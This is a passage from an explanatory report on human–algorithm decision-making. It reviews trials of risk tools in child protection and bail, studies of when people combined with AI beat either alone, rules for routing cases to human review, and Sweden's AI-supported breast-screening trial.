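The definition of an error is also incomplete, because it considers only what a defendant would do if released without bail. Some defendants would commit a crime even after posting bail, and requiring it from them counts as correct even though it doesn't prevent the crime. An earlier analysis of the trial by Imai, Jiang and colleagues separated these defendants from those whose misconduct cash bail would prevent, but this required stronger assumptions. Cash bail also doesn't always mean jail. Some people pay it and go home, while some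 who receive a signature bond stay in custody because immigration officials or another authority has asked the jail to hold them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their wider review of court studies that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### The child protection trial

Grimon and Mills studied a large county in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They have only minutes for each report and investigate about 30% of them. For randomly chosen families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the estimated chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years.

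The tool used several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection services, but not the new allegation. The team heard the allegation read aloud before checking the score, and had to decide unanimously what to do. The score came without a recommendation, and staff did not have to look at it. They recorded the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group, so control families did not start receiving scores partway through. A software fault changed some families' assignments early in the trial, and the researchers left out the 238 children affected.

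Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from across the state, starting 30 days after the report. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, with about 0.13 visits per child compared with 0.17 in the group without scores. Chance alone could produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, and the 95% margin of error runs from about a 43% fall to about a 2% rise.

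The researchers also combined six kinds of visit, including those for injuries, substance exposure and conditions that better care might have prevented, into a harm index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, a difference that would arise by chance about 4.6% of the time. For comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. Visits of all six kinds fell. The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not the method of combining them. When they instead counted visits of any of these kinds, the fall was 13% and the evidence was weaker.

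The most severe cases fell further, with the share of children in the worst 1% of the index dropping from 1.5% to 0.6%, although the researchers had not planned this test in advance. Total hospital visits hardly changed, which makes it less likely that families had stopped seeking care. In about 11% of the cases assigned to receive a score, staff tried to look it up but it was temporarily unavailable. Harm among those children was similar to that in the control group, as expected if the benefit came from the score.

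The trial found no clear effect on the number of new reports or foster care placements. It was too small to detect even fairly large changes in placements, and new reports may be a poor measure of harm because they depend on who notices a child.

### How the staff changed their investigations

The staff seem to have made better choices about which reports to investigate when they had the tool, though they didn't simply follow the scores. They investigated about the same share of reports with and without the tool, and they were not much more likely to investigate high-scoring children in either group.

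The best evidence comes from the children whom staff decided not to investigate. Because no investigation followed the first report, these children's later hospital visits indicate how much danger they were in. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, which suggests that staff were better at recognising which children could safely go without an investigation. This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the children whom staff did investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11% when the team had the score and 6% when it did not. The investigators did not normally see the score, so it probably did not affect how hard they looked.

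A high score was not always a good reason to investigate. In the previous year, the county had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little. The law also requires staff to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record, and bars them from investigating a family with a long record if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

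Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff some of the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time to consider what had changed. The teams' notes give some support for this. With the score available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or talked for at least 15 minutes. But the researchers cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded staff to consider the family's history.

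### Changes by race and income

Without the tool, staff were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With it, the gap was about 13 points smaller, though this reduction could be due to chance. The change was much clearer among children with below-average scores, where the gap fell from 43 points to about two. But the sample contained only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. When the researchers added information about race from hospital records, the estimated reduction was about half as large and no longer statistically significant.

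In the control group, children from low-income families (identified by whether the family received food stamps) had more hospital-recorded harm than other children. With the tool, this gap in the harm index fell by about 55%. The gaps for Black children, Hispanic children and girls fell by about 60% to 80%. None of these four changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper tested all four together and reported strong evidence of a change, but Grimon and Mills later found that a software command had produced the wrong result. The corrected test shows no clear evidence of a change.

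### Comparing the staff with the score alone

The law did not allow the county to make decisions by score alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule under which the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated. They applied it to the control group, where staff had decided without the tool.

When staff and the rule agreed, the researchers could use the child's actual outcome. When staff had investigated a child the rule would not have selected, the researchers assumed the child would have been just as well off without the investigation. When the rule would have selected a child staff had not investigated, the researchers subtracted an assumed benefit from the child's harm index, but never lowered the index below the level for a child with no relevant hospital visits. They repeated the calculation for a range of assumed benefits.

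These assumptions matter a great deal because the rule would have selected mostly different children from those the staff chose. Out of every 1,000 children, each method would select about 300 for investigation. Because the staff's choices were almost unrelated to the score, only about 90 children would be in both groups. Using the rule would remove about 210 of the staff's investigations and add 210 others, so the outcomes of about 420 children would depend on assumptions.

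The analysis assumes, in the rule's favour, that dropping an investigation never hurts a child and adding one never makes things worse. The rule therefore can't do worse than staff without the tool, so the useful comparison is with staff who had the tool. Their results were better than the rule's unless an investigation lowered the harm index by more than one standard deviation, about twice the difference between children in foster care and other children. But the difference between these staff and the rule was not statistically significant, so the trial gives some reason to prefer staff with the tool but does not show that they prevented more harm than the score alone would have.

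If some investigations do harm, for instance by frightening a family away from services, a child whose investigation the rule dropped might be better off. The researchers did not allow for this, so the comparison would then be less favourable to the rule than they intended.

Grimon and Mills also looked at children who had the highest score but whom staff had not investigated. These children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff worked without the tool, but only 0.1 above when staff had it. Requiring staff to investigate every child with the highest score might therefore have helped when they had no tool, but it would probably have added less once they could see the score.

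The simulation needs fewer assumptions to show whom the rule would investigate. The rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without the tool, with no sign that it would have reduced harm to them more than staff with the tool did. The evidence is less clear for Black children and girls. Staff with the tool had smaller gaps in investigation rates than the rule in all four comparisons, but some of these estimates are imprecise. The rule's gaps may be larger partly because the score relies heavily on past contact with child protection services, so families the county has often investigated tend to score higher.

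### Why the results differ

The Colorado tool saved its users more work than Dane County's did. Dane County's tool summarised a few facts about a defendant's age and criminal record and recommended a decision. The Colorado score condensed years of scattered records that staff would otherwise have had to search, but staff still had to decide what it meant for the new report.

The Colorado staff also knew that they had information the tool lacked. Their training had stressed that the score summarised a family's history and did not include the new allegation, so they could treat a high score as only part of the evidence. A bail judge also knows things that a tool does not, but most of what predicts a missed court date may already be in the record.

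Group discussion may have helped too. A member of the Colorado team who gave the score too much weight had to persuade four colleagues, while the judge decided alone. Grimon and Mills found some signs that the tool reduced disparities more in larger teams, but no clear difference in its overall effect on harm. The county did not choose team sizes at random, and neither trial compared groups with individuals.

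The trials also measured different things. In Dane County, the researchers judged a decision by whether it correctly predicted what the defendant would do if released. A judge who found a way to keep risky defendants out of trouble would get no credit for it in the analysis of errors. In Colorado, the researchers measured how children fared afterwards. Staff could improve that result by choosing the children whom an investigation would help most, even if others were in greater danger.

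The contrast may also be smaller than it appears, because the Colorado results are only just distinguishable from chance and the bail trial could have missed a modest benefit. Grimon and Mills mention another trial of a similar tool in a different child protection agency. That trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted it, and it was too small to show whether children were better off.

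### When people learn from the tool during a trial

In Dane County, the same judge handled cases with and without the tool, and in Colorado the same social workers did. If using the tool changed how they decided cases without it, the control group does not show what would have happened if the tool had never been introduced.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that such a trial can confuse. Suppose a judge makes errors at these rates:

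| | Tool hidden | Tool shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who has never used the tool before | 30% | 28% |
| Judge who has used it for months | 26% | 24% |

The immediate effect is the change when a judge sees the tool for the first time, here a fall of two points. The habituation effect is the further change as the judge gets used to it, from 28% to 24%. Together they make up the global effect, a fall of six points, which is what a court needs to know before it introduces the tool everywhere:

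global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The skilling effect is the change in a person's performance that remains after the tool is taken away. This judge learned from the tool and now makes errors in 26% of cases without it, down from 30% at the start.

When a trial randomises case by case, the judge soon has some experience of the tool, even when deciding cases without it. The measured gain would then tend towards the difference in the bottom row, between 26% and 24%, which is about two points instead of six. The bias can also go the other way. If the judge had come to depend on the tool and made errors in 34% of cases without it, the measured gain would be about ten points, partly because the tool had damaged the judge's own skills.

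Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They also examined three patterns, in which people increasingly trust a tool, grow tired of its alerts, or gradually learn when to rely on it. Randomising case by case gave biased estimates of the effects in all three.

The researchers in both field trials looked for such problems. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make it more plausible that one case had not affected another. Imai and colleagues had tested whether earlier recommendations influenced the judge's later decisions and found no evidence that they did, but acknowledged that their test might have missed an effect. In Colorado, control-group children did not do clearly better or worse on days when staff saw more scores for other families.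 When the sample was divided into quarters by when children entered the trial, the estimated benefit was similar in the first three quarters but disappeared in the last, perhaps because little time was left to observe hospital visits. All these estimates were imprecise.

Grimon and Mills argue that if staff learned from the tool, the control group would also have benefited, and the trial would have understated the tool's effect. This is true if what staff learned was useful. But if staff got used to having a score and paid less attention to families without one, the trial would have overstated the effect.

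Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning the tool to people rather than to individual cases. Some people would always have it, some would never have it, and others would either start or stop using it at different dates. Comparing those who always have it with those who never do gives the global effect. Comparing those who have just started with those who never have it gives the immediate effect, and comparing them with those who have always had it gives the habituation effect. The decisions of those who have just stopped show whether the tool has left people better or worse at deciding alone.

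A simpler trial, in which half the staff have the tool throughout, can estimate the global effect with fewer people but cannot separate learning from dependence. Both designs need many decision-makers because people differ in skill and each person belongs to only one group at a time, so a court with one judge could not use either. In the Colorado county, where team members changed from day to day, researchers would probably have to assign the tool to whole offices or agencies to keep the groups separate.

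## When does a person with an algorithm beat the algorithm alone?

Staff may decide better with an algorithm than without it, yet do no better than the algorithm alone. Complementarity means that a person and an algorithm together decide better than either does alone. It requires the person to know something the algorithm does not, to make mistakes on different cases from the algorithm, and to be able to tell which of the two to trust when they disagree.

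### How far the errors overlap

Suppose a benefits officer and an algorithm each decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and each gets 80 right. What they can achieve together depends on how far their errors overlap:

| Errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Right together, with perfect choices | Right together, if the officer settles three in four disagreements correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
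| On the same 20 cases | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Independent of each other | 64 | 32 | 4 | 96 | 88 |
| Never on the same case | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 90 |

If the officer and the algorithm make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so nothing prompts the officer to look again. If they never make the same mistake, every error shows up as a disagreement. But an officer who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would get about 80 cases right in every row.

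People are most likely to make different mistakes from an algorithm when they have different information. Grimon and Mills describe how staff in Colorado heard the new allegation, which the score left out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions.

A person has a harder time adding anything when the algorithm is more accurate than they are. Suppose that out of 100 cases, the algorithm gets 90 right and the officer 80, with independent errors. They disagree on 26 cases, and the algorithm is right in 18 of them. To beat the algorithm, the officer therefore has to settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly. An officer who settled 60% of them correctly would get about 88 cases right overall, which is better than the officer alone but worse than the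 algorithm alone.

### What pooled experiments found

This pattern is common in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how they did together. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but did worse than the better of the two alone:

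| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (standard deviations) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Making a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output.

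Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to rely on the AI. In a study they cite, which used the same design for several tasks, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. If errors on the reviews were independent and people kept every answer on which they and the AI agreed, they settled about 60% of the disagreements correctly. They would have had to settle 69% of them correctly to match the AI alone.

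Results vary widely around the average, and the experiments may not resemble real workplaces. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) replies that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Participants in a typical study had one session with about 30 cases, no practice, and no information about which answers were right. Of the 74 studies that reported the experiments, only 10 gave any participants that information. When participants saw both the right answers and explanations of the AI's answers, the person and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though this could be due to chance. When they saw explanations but not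 the right answers, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. None of the experiments randomly varied whether people saw the right answers, so other differences between the studies may explain these results.

Later evidence on generative AI shows the same shortfall. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 peer-reviewed papers. People working with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the analysis cannot establish that dividing the work caused this. Only 54 of some 450 experiments had measured the AI alone, so most could not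 show whether adding a person improved on the AI's performance.

### Why radiologists gained little from an accurate AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how experts combine an AI's predictions with their own knowledge by asking 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used.

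Every radiologist worked under all four conditions, most in random order. Some diagnosed the same patient under each condition, with at least two weeks between readings to make them less likely to remember the case. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own estimates reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' view. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly change their accuracy on average.

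The average effect on doctors' accuracy was close to zero because the AI's predictions helped in some cases and did harm in others. Doctors improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to doctors giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as separate evidence, even though they came from the same X-ray the doctors were reading.

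Their model of how the doctors combined the evidence is:

log odds after seeing the AI = d × log odds from the doctor's own reading + b × evidence from the AI

The odds are the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A doctor who combined the evidence correctly would have d and b both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to the doctor's own reading. The estimates were 0.88 for d and 0.26 for b. The doctors also seem to have counted all of the AI's evidence, including what they had already seen for themselves.

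Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A doctor notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI also predicts 30%, because of the same shadow. Its prediction adds no new information, so the doctor should stay at 30%. A doctor who counted the shadow twice, with full weight each time, would go up to 62%. With the estimated weights, the doctor would go up to about 40%. Giving the AI too little weight makes the error smaller here, but the doctor's estimate is still too high.

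If the doctors' only mistake had been giving the AI too little weight, its predictions would still have helped them, though less than they should have. Accurate predictions could make a diagnosis worse because the doctors also double counted evidence. When the researchers simulated the best way to divide the work, most X-rays went either to the AI alone or to a doctor without the AI. If the doctors had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a doctor who could see the AI's prediction.

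These results are averages, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed the same data and found that, among doctors of similar accuracy, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. This fits the idea that people need to know when to trust themselves, though doctors with well-judged confidence may also differ in other ways.

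*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a smaller study, found that radiologists with a model's support were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. By the researchers' measures, eight of the 11 radiologists had well-calibrated confidence with the model, compared with two without it.

### When people cannot judge their own accuracy

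In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether laypeople could judge their own accuracy and an algorithm's. Of the online workers who took part, 1,156 predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested, and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. Each participant estimated the risk for 40 people and earned more for better estimates.

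The score for each estimate was 1 minus the square of the error, so a perfect prediction scored 1 and an answer of 50% always scored 0.75. The researchers randomly assigned participants to several ways of using the algorithm, including these:

| What participants saw | Average score, defendants | Average score, borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
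| The prediction, after making their own estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The prediction, then the real outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Without the algorithm, participants predicted what defendants would do no better than someone who answered 50% every time. The algorithm's prediction usually helped, but no group did as well as the algorithm alone.

More confident participants were no more accurate in any group, and they were less accurate in two of the groups judging borrowers. Participants who had seen better predictions did not rate the algorithm as more accurate. Of the ten groups that used the algorithm, only one relied more on its better predictions, and three relied less on them.

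The test was difficult because most participants never learned the outcomes, so they had little basis for judging accuracy, and those who did saw only 40 cases. A loan officer with years of experience might do better. But an agency that relies on staff to notice bad predictions has the same problem if its staff rarely learn the outcomes.

The participants also used the algorithm differently depending on a defendant's race. When it predicted a higher risk than people usually did, they gave its prediction about half the weight in their judgments of Black defendants, but 12% for White defendants. Having participants make their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's reduced this gap from 38 percentage points to seven.

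### Do the usual remedies work?

Explanations are meant to help people notice when an algorithm has given too much weight to the wrong facts. But in Green and Chen's experiment, participants who were shown which facts had raised or lowered each prediction did no better than those who saw only the number. The 2024 pooled analysis found no clear benefit either. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI improved more on people alone when the AI gave explanations, but the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

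Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what happened. But in Green and Chen's experiment, which was too early to be included in the reanalysis, showing participants the outcomes made their predictions worse than showing them only the algorithm's prediction. After the first outcome, many switched to extreme answers, and predictions of 0% became 1.8 times as common for defendants and 2.8 times as common for borrowers. A single default does not show that a 30% estimate was wrong, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or delayed feedback can hinder learning. Feedback may therefore work better for tasks with a clear answer, such as finding a fracture, than for forecasts.

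Agarwal and colleagues told the radiologists how accurate the AI was and that it used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples of its predictions, and required them to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had already used AI tools in radiology, but the radiologists still misused the predictions. A short course on how a tool works therefore does not seem to be enough. Training aimed at double counting might do more, but the experiment did not test it.

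**Deciding before seeing the score** was the most successful method in Green and Chen's experiment. In predictions about defendants, it closed 60% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, compared with 46% for showing the prediction alone. Participants' first estimates were better than those of people who never saw the algorithm, apparently because they had learned from its earlier predictions, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. In the radiology experiment, 35 doctors recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The estimates of double counting include their answers, which gives some reason to doubt that forming an opinion first prevents that mistake.

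Withholding some facts from an algorithm can make its errors more different from a person's and make it clearer what the person should add. The Colorado tool, which used past records but not the new allegation, is an encouraging example, but the trial did not compare it with a version that used both. In the radiology experiment, the AI's predictions helped doctors no more when they also had a clinical history, which the AI lacked, than when they had only the X-ray.

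Withholding facts from the algorithm also makes it less accurate. Suppose it would get 90 of 100 cases right with the full file but gets only 80 right without some of the facts. An officer who has those facts also gets 80 right, with independent errors. The two are both right in 64 cases and disagree in 32, so the officer has to settle 26 of the disagreements correctly for them to reach 90 together. If the officer settled only 24 correctly, the total would be 88, and the agency would have done better to give the algorithm the full file and follow it.

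### Do people add less as models improve?

A person has less to correct when a model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gets 980 of 1,000 cases right and an officer gets 800 right, with independent errors. The officer would be right in about 16 of the 20 cases the model gets wrong, so even always choosing correctly between their answers would raise accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points over the model alone. The two would disagree in about 212 cases, and the officer would lower accuracy by settling fewer than about 92% of them correctly.

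Medical studies suggest that AI alone is increasingly the stronger of the two, at least on written cases. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, reviewers rated answers to cases from Kenya. For agreement with medical guidelines, local clinicians averaged 2.86, while the language models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. OpenAI's o3 also scored higher than the clinicians for taking account of local conditions, by 4.86 to 4.33. But a written case gives everyone the same facts, so it leaves out what a clinician could see in person, such as a patient struggling to breathe.

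Doctors do not always benefit from using a model that outperforms them. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* describes a randomised trial in which a language model did not improve doctors' diagnoses, even though the model alone did better than the doctors. It also cites a study that did find an improvement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled trials of this kind and found that clinicians with AI did not always do better than AI alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. They also report factual error rates of about 26% to 36%, so a careful reader would have many errors to correct.

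People may contribute more when they can question a model than when they only receive its answer. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked interactively with a model improved by 16 to 24 percentage points. They improved even on questions the model could not answer alone, and with a model that scored below the typical person. In a second set of data, where people only received the AI's advice, they gained nothing on questions it got wrong. The paper uses "synergy" to mean an improvement over the person alone, so its average gains do not show that the pairs beat the AI.

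The evidence does not yet show how fast the human contribution is shrinking. The shortfall in the pooled experiments was 0.35 standard deviations for generative AI, compared with 0.23 in the earlier review, but the margins of error overlap and the tasks differ. The models are also out of date. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* used GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and o3 is from 2025.

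### What people add besides accuracy

All these experiments scored people against an answer that the researchers had chosen, so a person who thought the question itself was wrong would get no credit. In Michigan, averaging a claimant's quarterly wages was agency policy, so an audit based on that policy would have counted an employee's refusal to do it as an error. Such objections would still be needed with a better model, because even a tool that predicted medical costs perfectly would be a poor guide to which patients were sickest.

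People involved in the process may not object, and their objections may have no effect. Michigan's investigators applied the averaging rule, and Robodebt continued despite repeated tribunal rulings against it. A lawyer with the power to stop a rule may prevent more errors by reading it once than many officers would by checking individual cases against it. A language model might also detect that a rule conflicts with the law, but someone would still need the authority to change it.

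People can also pursue aims that the algorithm's predictions don't cover. Grimon and Mills suggest, for example, that the Colorado staff considered whether another investigation would help a child. Developers could build some of these aims into a tool, but they would first have to decide how much each one matters.

Some decisions also need a person who can explain them to those affected and correct them if necessary. Green and Chen warn that automated advice can weaken this accountability by making people feel less responsible for their decisions. An officer who always follows the software's recommendation may be unable to explain a refusal.

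## Which decisions should go to a person?

Few agencies have enough staff to examine every case carefully. An agency can have a person review every case, only those where the algorithm is uncertain, only adverse decisions such as refusals, or only the decisions that people appeal.

Suppose an algorithm decides 10,000 benefit applications. It is wrong in 2% of 8,000 easy cases, 10% of 1,500 harder ones and 30% of the last 500, for a total of 460 errors. It refuses 2,000 applicants, 240 of them wrongly, and wrongly approves 220. Each error costs $1,000 and each review costs $30. A reviewer decides each case afresh and is wrong 6% of the time. One in five wrongly refused applicants appeals, as does one in 20 rightly refused applicants.

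| Cases a person reviews | Reviews | Errors left | Cost of reviews and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 460 | $460,000 |
| Every case | 10,000 | 600 | $900,000 |
| Uncertain cases | 2,000 | 280 | $340,000 |
| Refusals | 2,000 | 340 | $400,000 |
| Appeals | 136 | 420 | $424,000 |

Reviewing every case costs the most and leaves the most errors, because these reviewers are less accurate than the algorithm on the easy cases. Reviewers who were wrong only 1% of the time would leave 100 errors. But having them read the 8,000 easy cases would cost $240,000 and prevent 80 errors, which is $3,000 to prevent each $1,000 error. Even reviewers this accurate would not correct a bad rule that they had to apply themselves, such as Michigan's averaging of wages.

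If people review only uncertain cases, they miss the 160 errors in the easy cases, and if they review only refusals, they miss the 220 wrongful approvals. The adverse decision isn't always obvious, either. In child protection, leaving a family alone may be the decision that harms the child.

Reviewing only appeals is cheap for the agency, but 192 wrongly refused applicants never appeal, and nobody appeals a wrongful approval. Those who do appeal may go without the money while they wait.

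### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the algorithm's chance of error in a case, r the reviewer's chance of error, L the cost of an error and C the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected cost is p × L. With one, it is C + r × L. A review therefore pays when:

p > r + C / L

With the figures above, the threshold is 6% + 3%, or 9%. Reviewing a case with a 30% chance of error saves $210 on average, and reviewing one with a 10% chance saves $10. Reviewing an easy case loses $70.

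The threshold falls as errors become more costly, from 16% if an error costs $300 to 7% if it costs $3,000. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful approval therefore has a reason to review more of its refusals. If it can't afford every review that would save more than it costs, it should start with the ones that save the most.

The threshold has to be based on the reviewer's error rate for the kind of case in question, because people often struggle with the same cases as the algorithm. If reviewers were wrong in 28% of the hardest cases, the threshold for those cases would be 31%, and leaving them to the algorithm would be cheaper.

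### When the algorithm is confidently wrong

The rule relies on the algorithm's own estimate of its chance of error. Suppose 200 of the 8,000 easy cases come from people who have just changed jobs, and the algorithm gets half of them wrong. It gets only 60 of the other 7,800 wrong, so its error rate across the 8,000 is still 2%, as it estimated. None of the 200 cases goes to a person, although reviewing them would cost $6,000 and prevent 88 errors.

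The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* warns against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person. The system may fail to detect that a case is unusual, or it may register high uncertainty but have no way to pass the case on.

Reviewing a random sample of the easy cases guards against this. A sample of 400 would cost $12,000 and contain about eight errors. About five of those would involve people who had just changed jobs, a pattern worth investigating. But the reviewers would also wrongly disagree with the algorithm in about 24 cases, so a second expert should settle the disagreements, as in the audit sampling described earlier.

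### Training a model to hand over cases

The threshold rule can be built into the model, a method called learning to defer. In 1970 C. K. Chow studied when a classifier should decline to answer, but that approach did not model how well someone else would handle the declined cases. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri introduced training the predictor and the hand-over rule together in 2016, and Madras and colleagues added human experts' decisions in 2018.

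*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) sets out the basic version. One part of the model, h, predicts the answer y from the record x. Another part, r(x), is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if it does not. If m is the expert's answer, training aims to minimise the average of:

(1 − r(x)) × [1 if h(x) is wrong] + r(x) × [1 if m is wrong]

Under the best rule, a case goes to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes a version with a threshold, where a case goes to the expert only if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by a set amount. In the benefits example, that amount would be three percentage points, which is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

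It can work better to hand over only the cases where people make fewer errors than the algorithm, instead of every uncertain case. Suppose the algorithm has a 20% chance of error both when an applicant's documents conflict and when it has to forecast next year's income. Caseworkers make errors in 5% of the cases with conflicting documents and 25% of the forecasts. The algorithm should hand over the cases with conflicting documents and keep the forecasts, even though its own error rate is the same for both.

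To learn this, the model needs examples of the experts' decisions. Having caseworkers decide 10,000 past applications at $30 each would cost $300,000, as much as reviewing every case once. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that earlier methods generally ignored this cost and proposes choosing which expert decisions to collect. The experts may also change as caseworkers leave or gain experience. Even with plenty of data, the model could be confident but wrong about a new kind of case, and so decide it instead of sending it to a person.

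A person can also decide with the algorithm's advice. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds this option to the usual choice between the model and the expert. Whether to show the advice matters because, as the previous section described, radiologists shown an AI's predictions did better in some cases and worse in others.

### Sweden's breast-screening trial

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each scan. In Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI system decided whether a scan needed one reader or two. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI scored each scan in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10. One radiologist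 read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

The radiologists could see the score. For scans scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to reveal only after reading the scan themselves. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. It adds interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

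| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, could be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". The margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. There is firmer evidence that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, because 18% is below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

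The higher share found at screening doesn't necessarily mean that fewer dangerous cancers were missed. The two groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start, but the table lists 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, and finding them early may help, but others might never have caused harm. The AI group did not have more low-grade non-invasive cancers, but it had 100 low-grade invasive cancers, compared with 67 in the other group.

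The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from choosing the number of readers, because the AI also gave radiologists a score and marked suspicious areas. The radiologists were also experienced, with 11 of the 16 reading more than 5,000 scans a year.

The radiologists' judgement still mattered. The AI flagged 655 scans as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 recalled overall.

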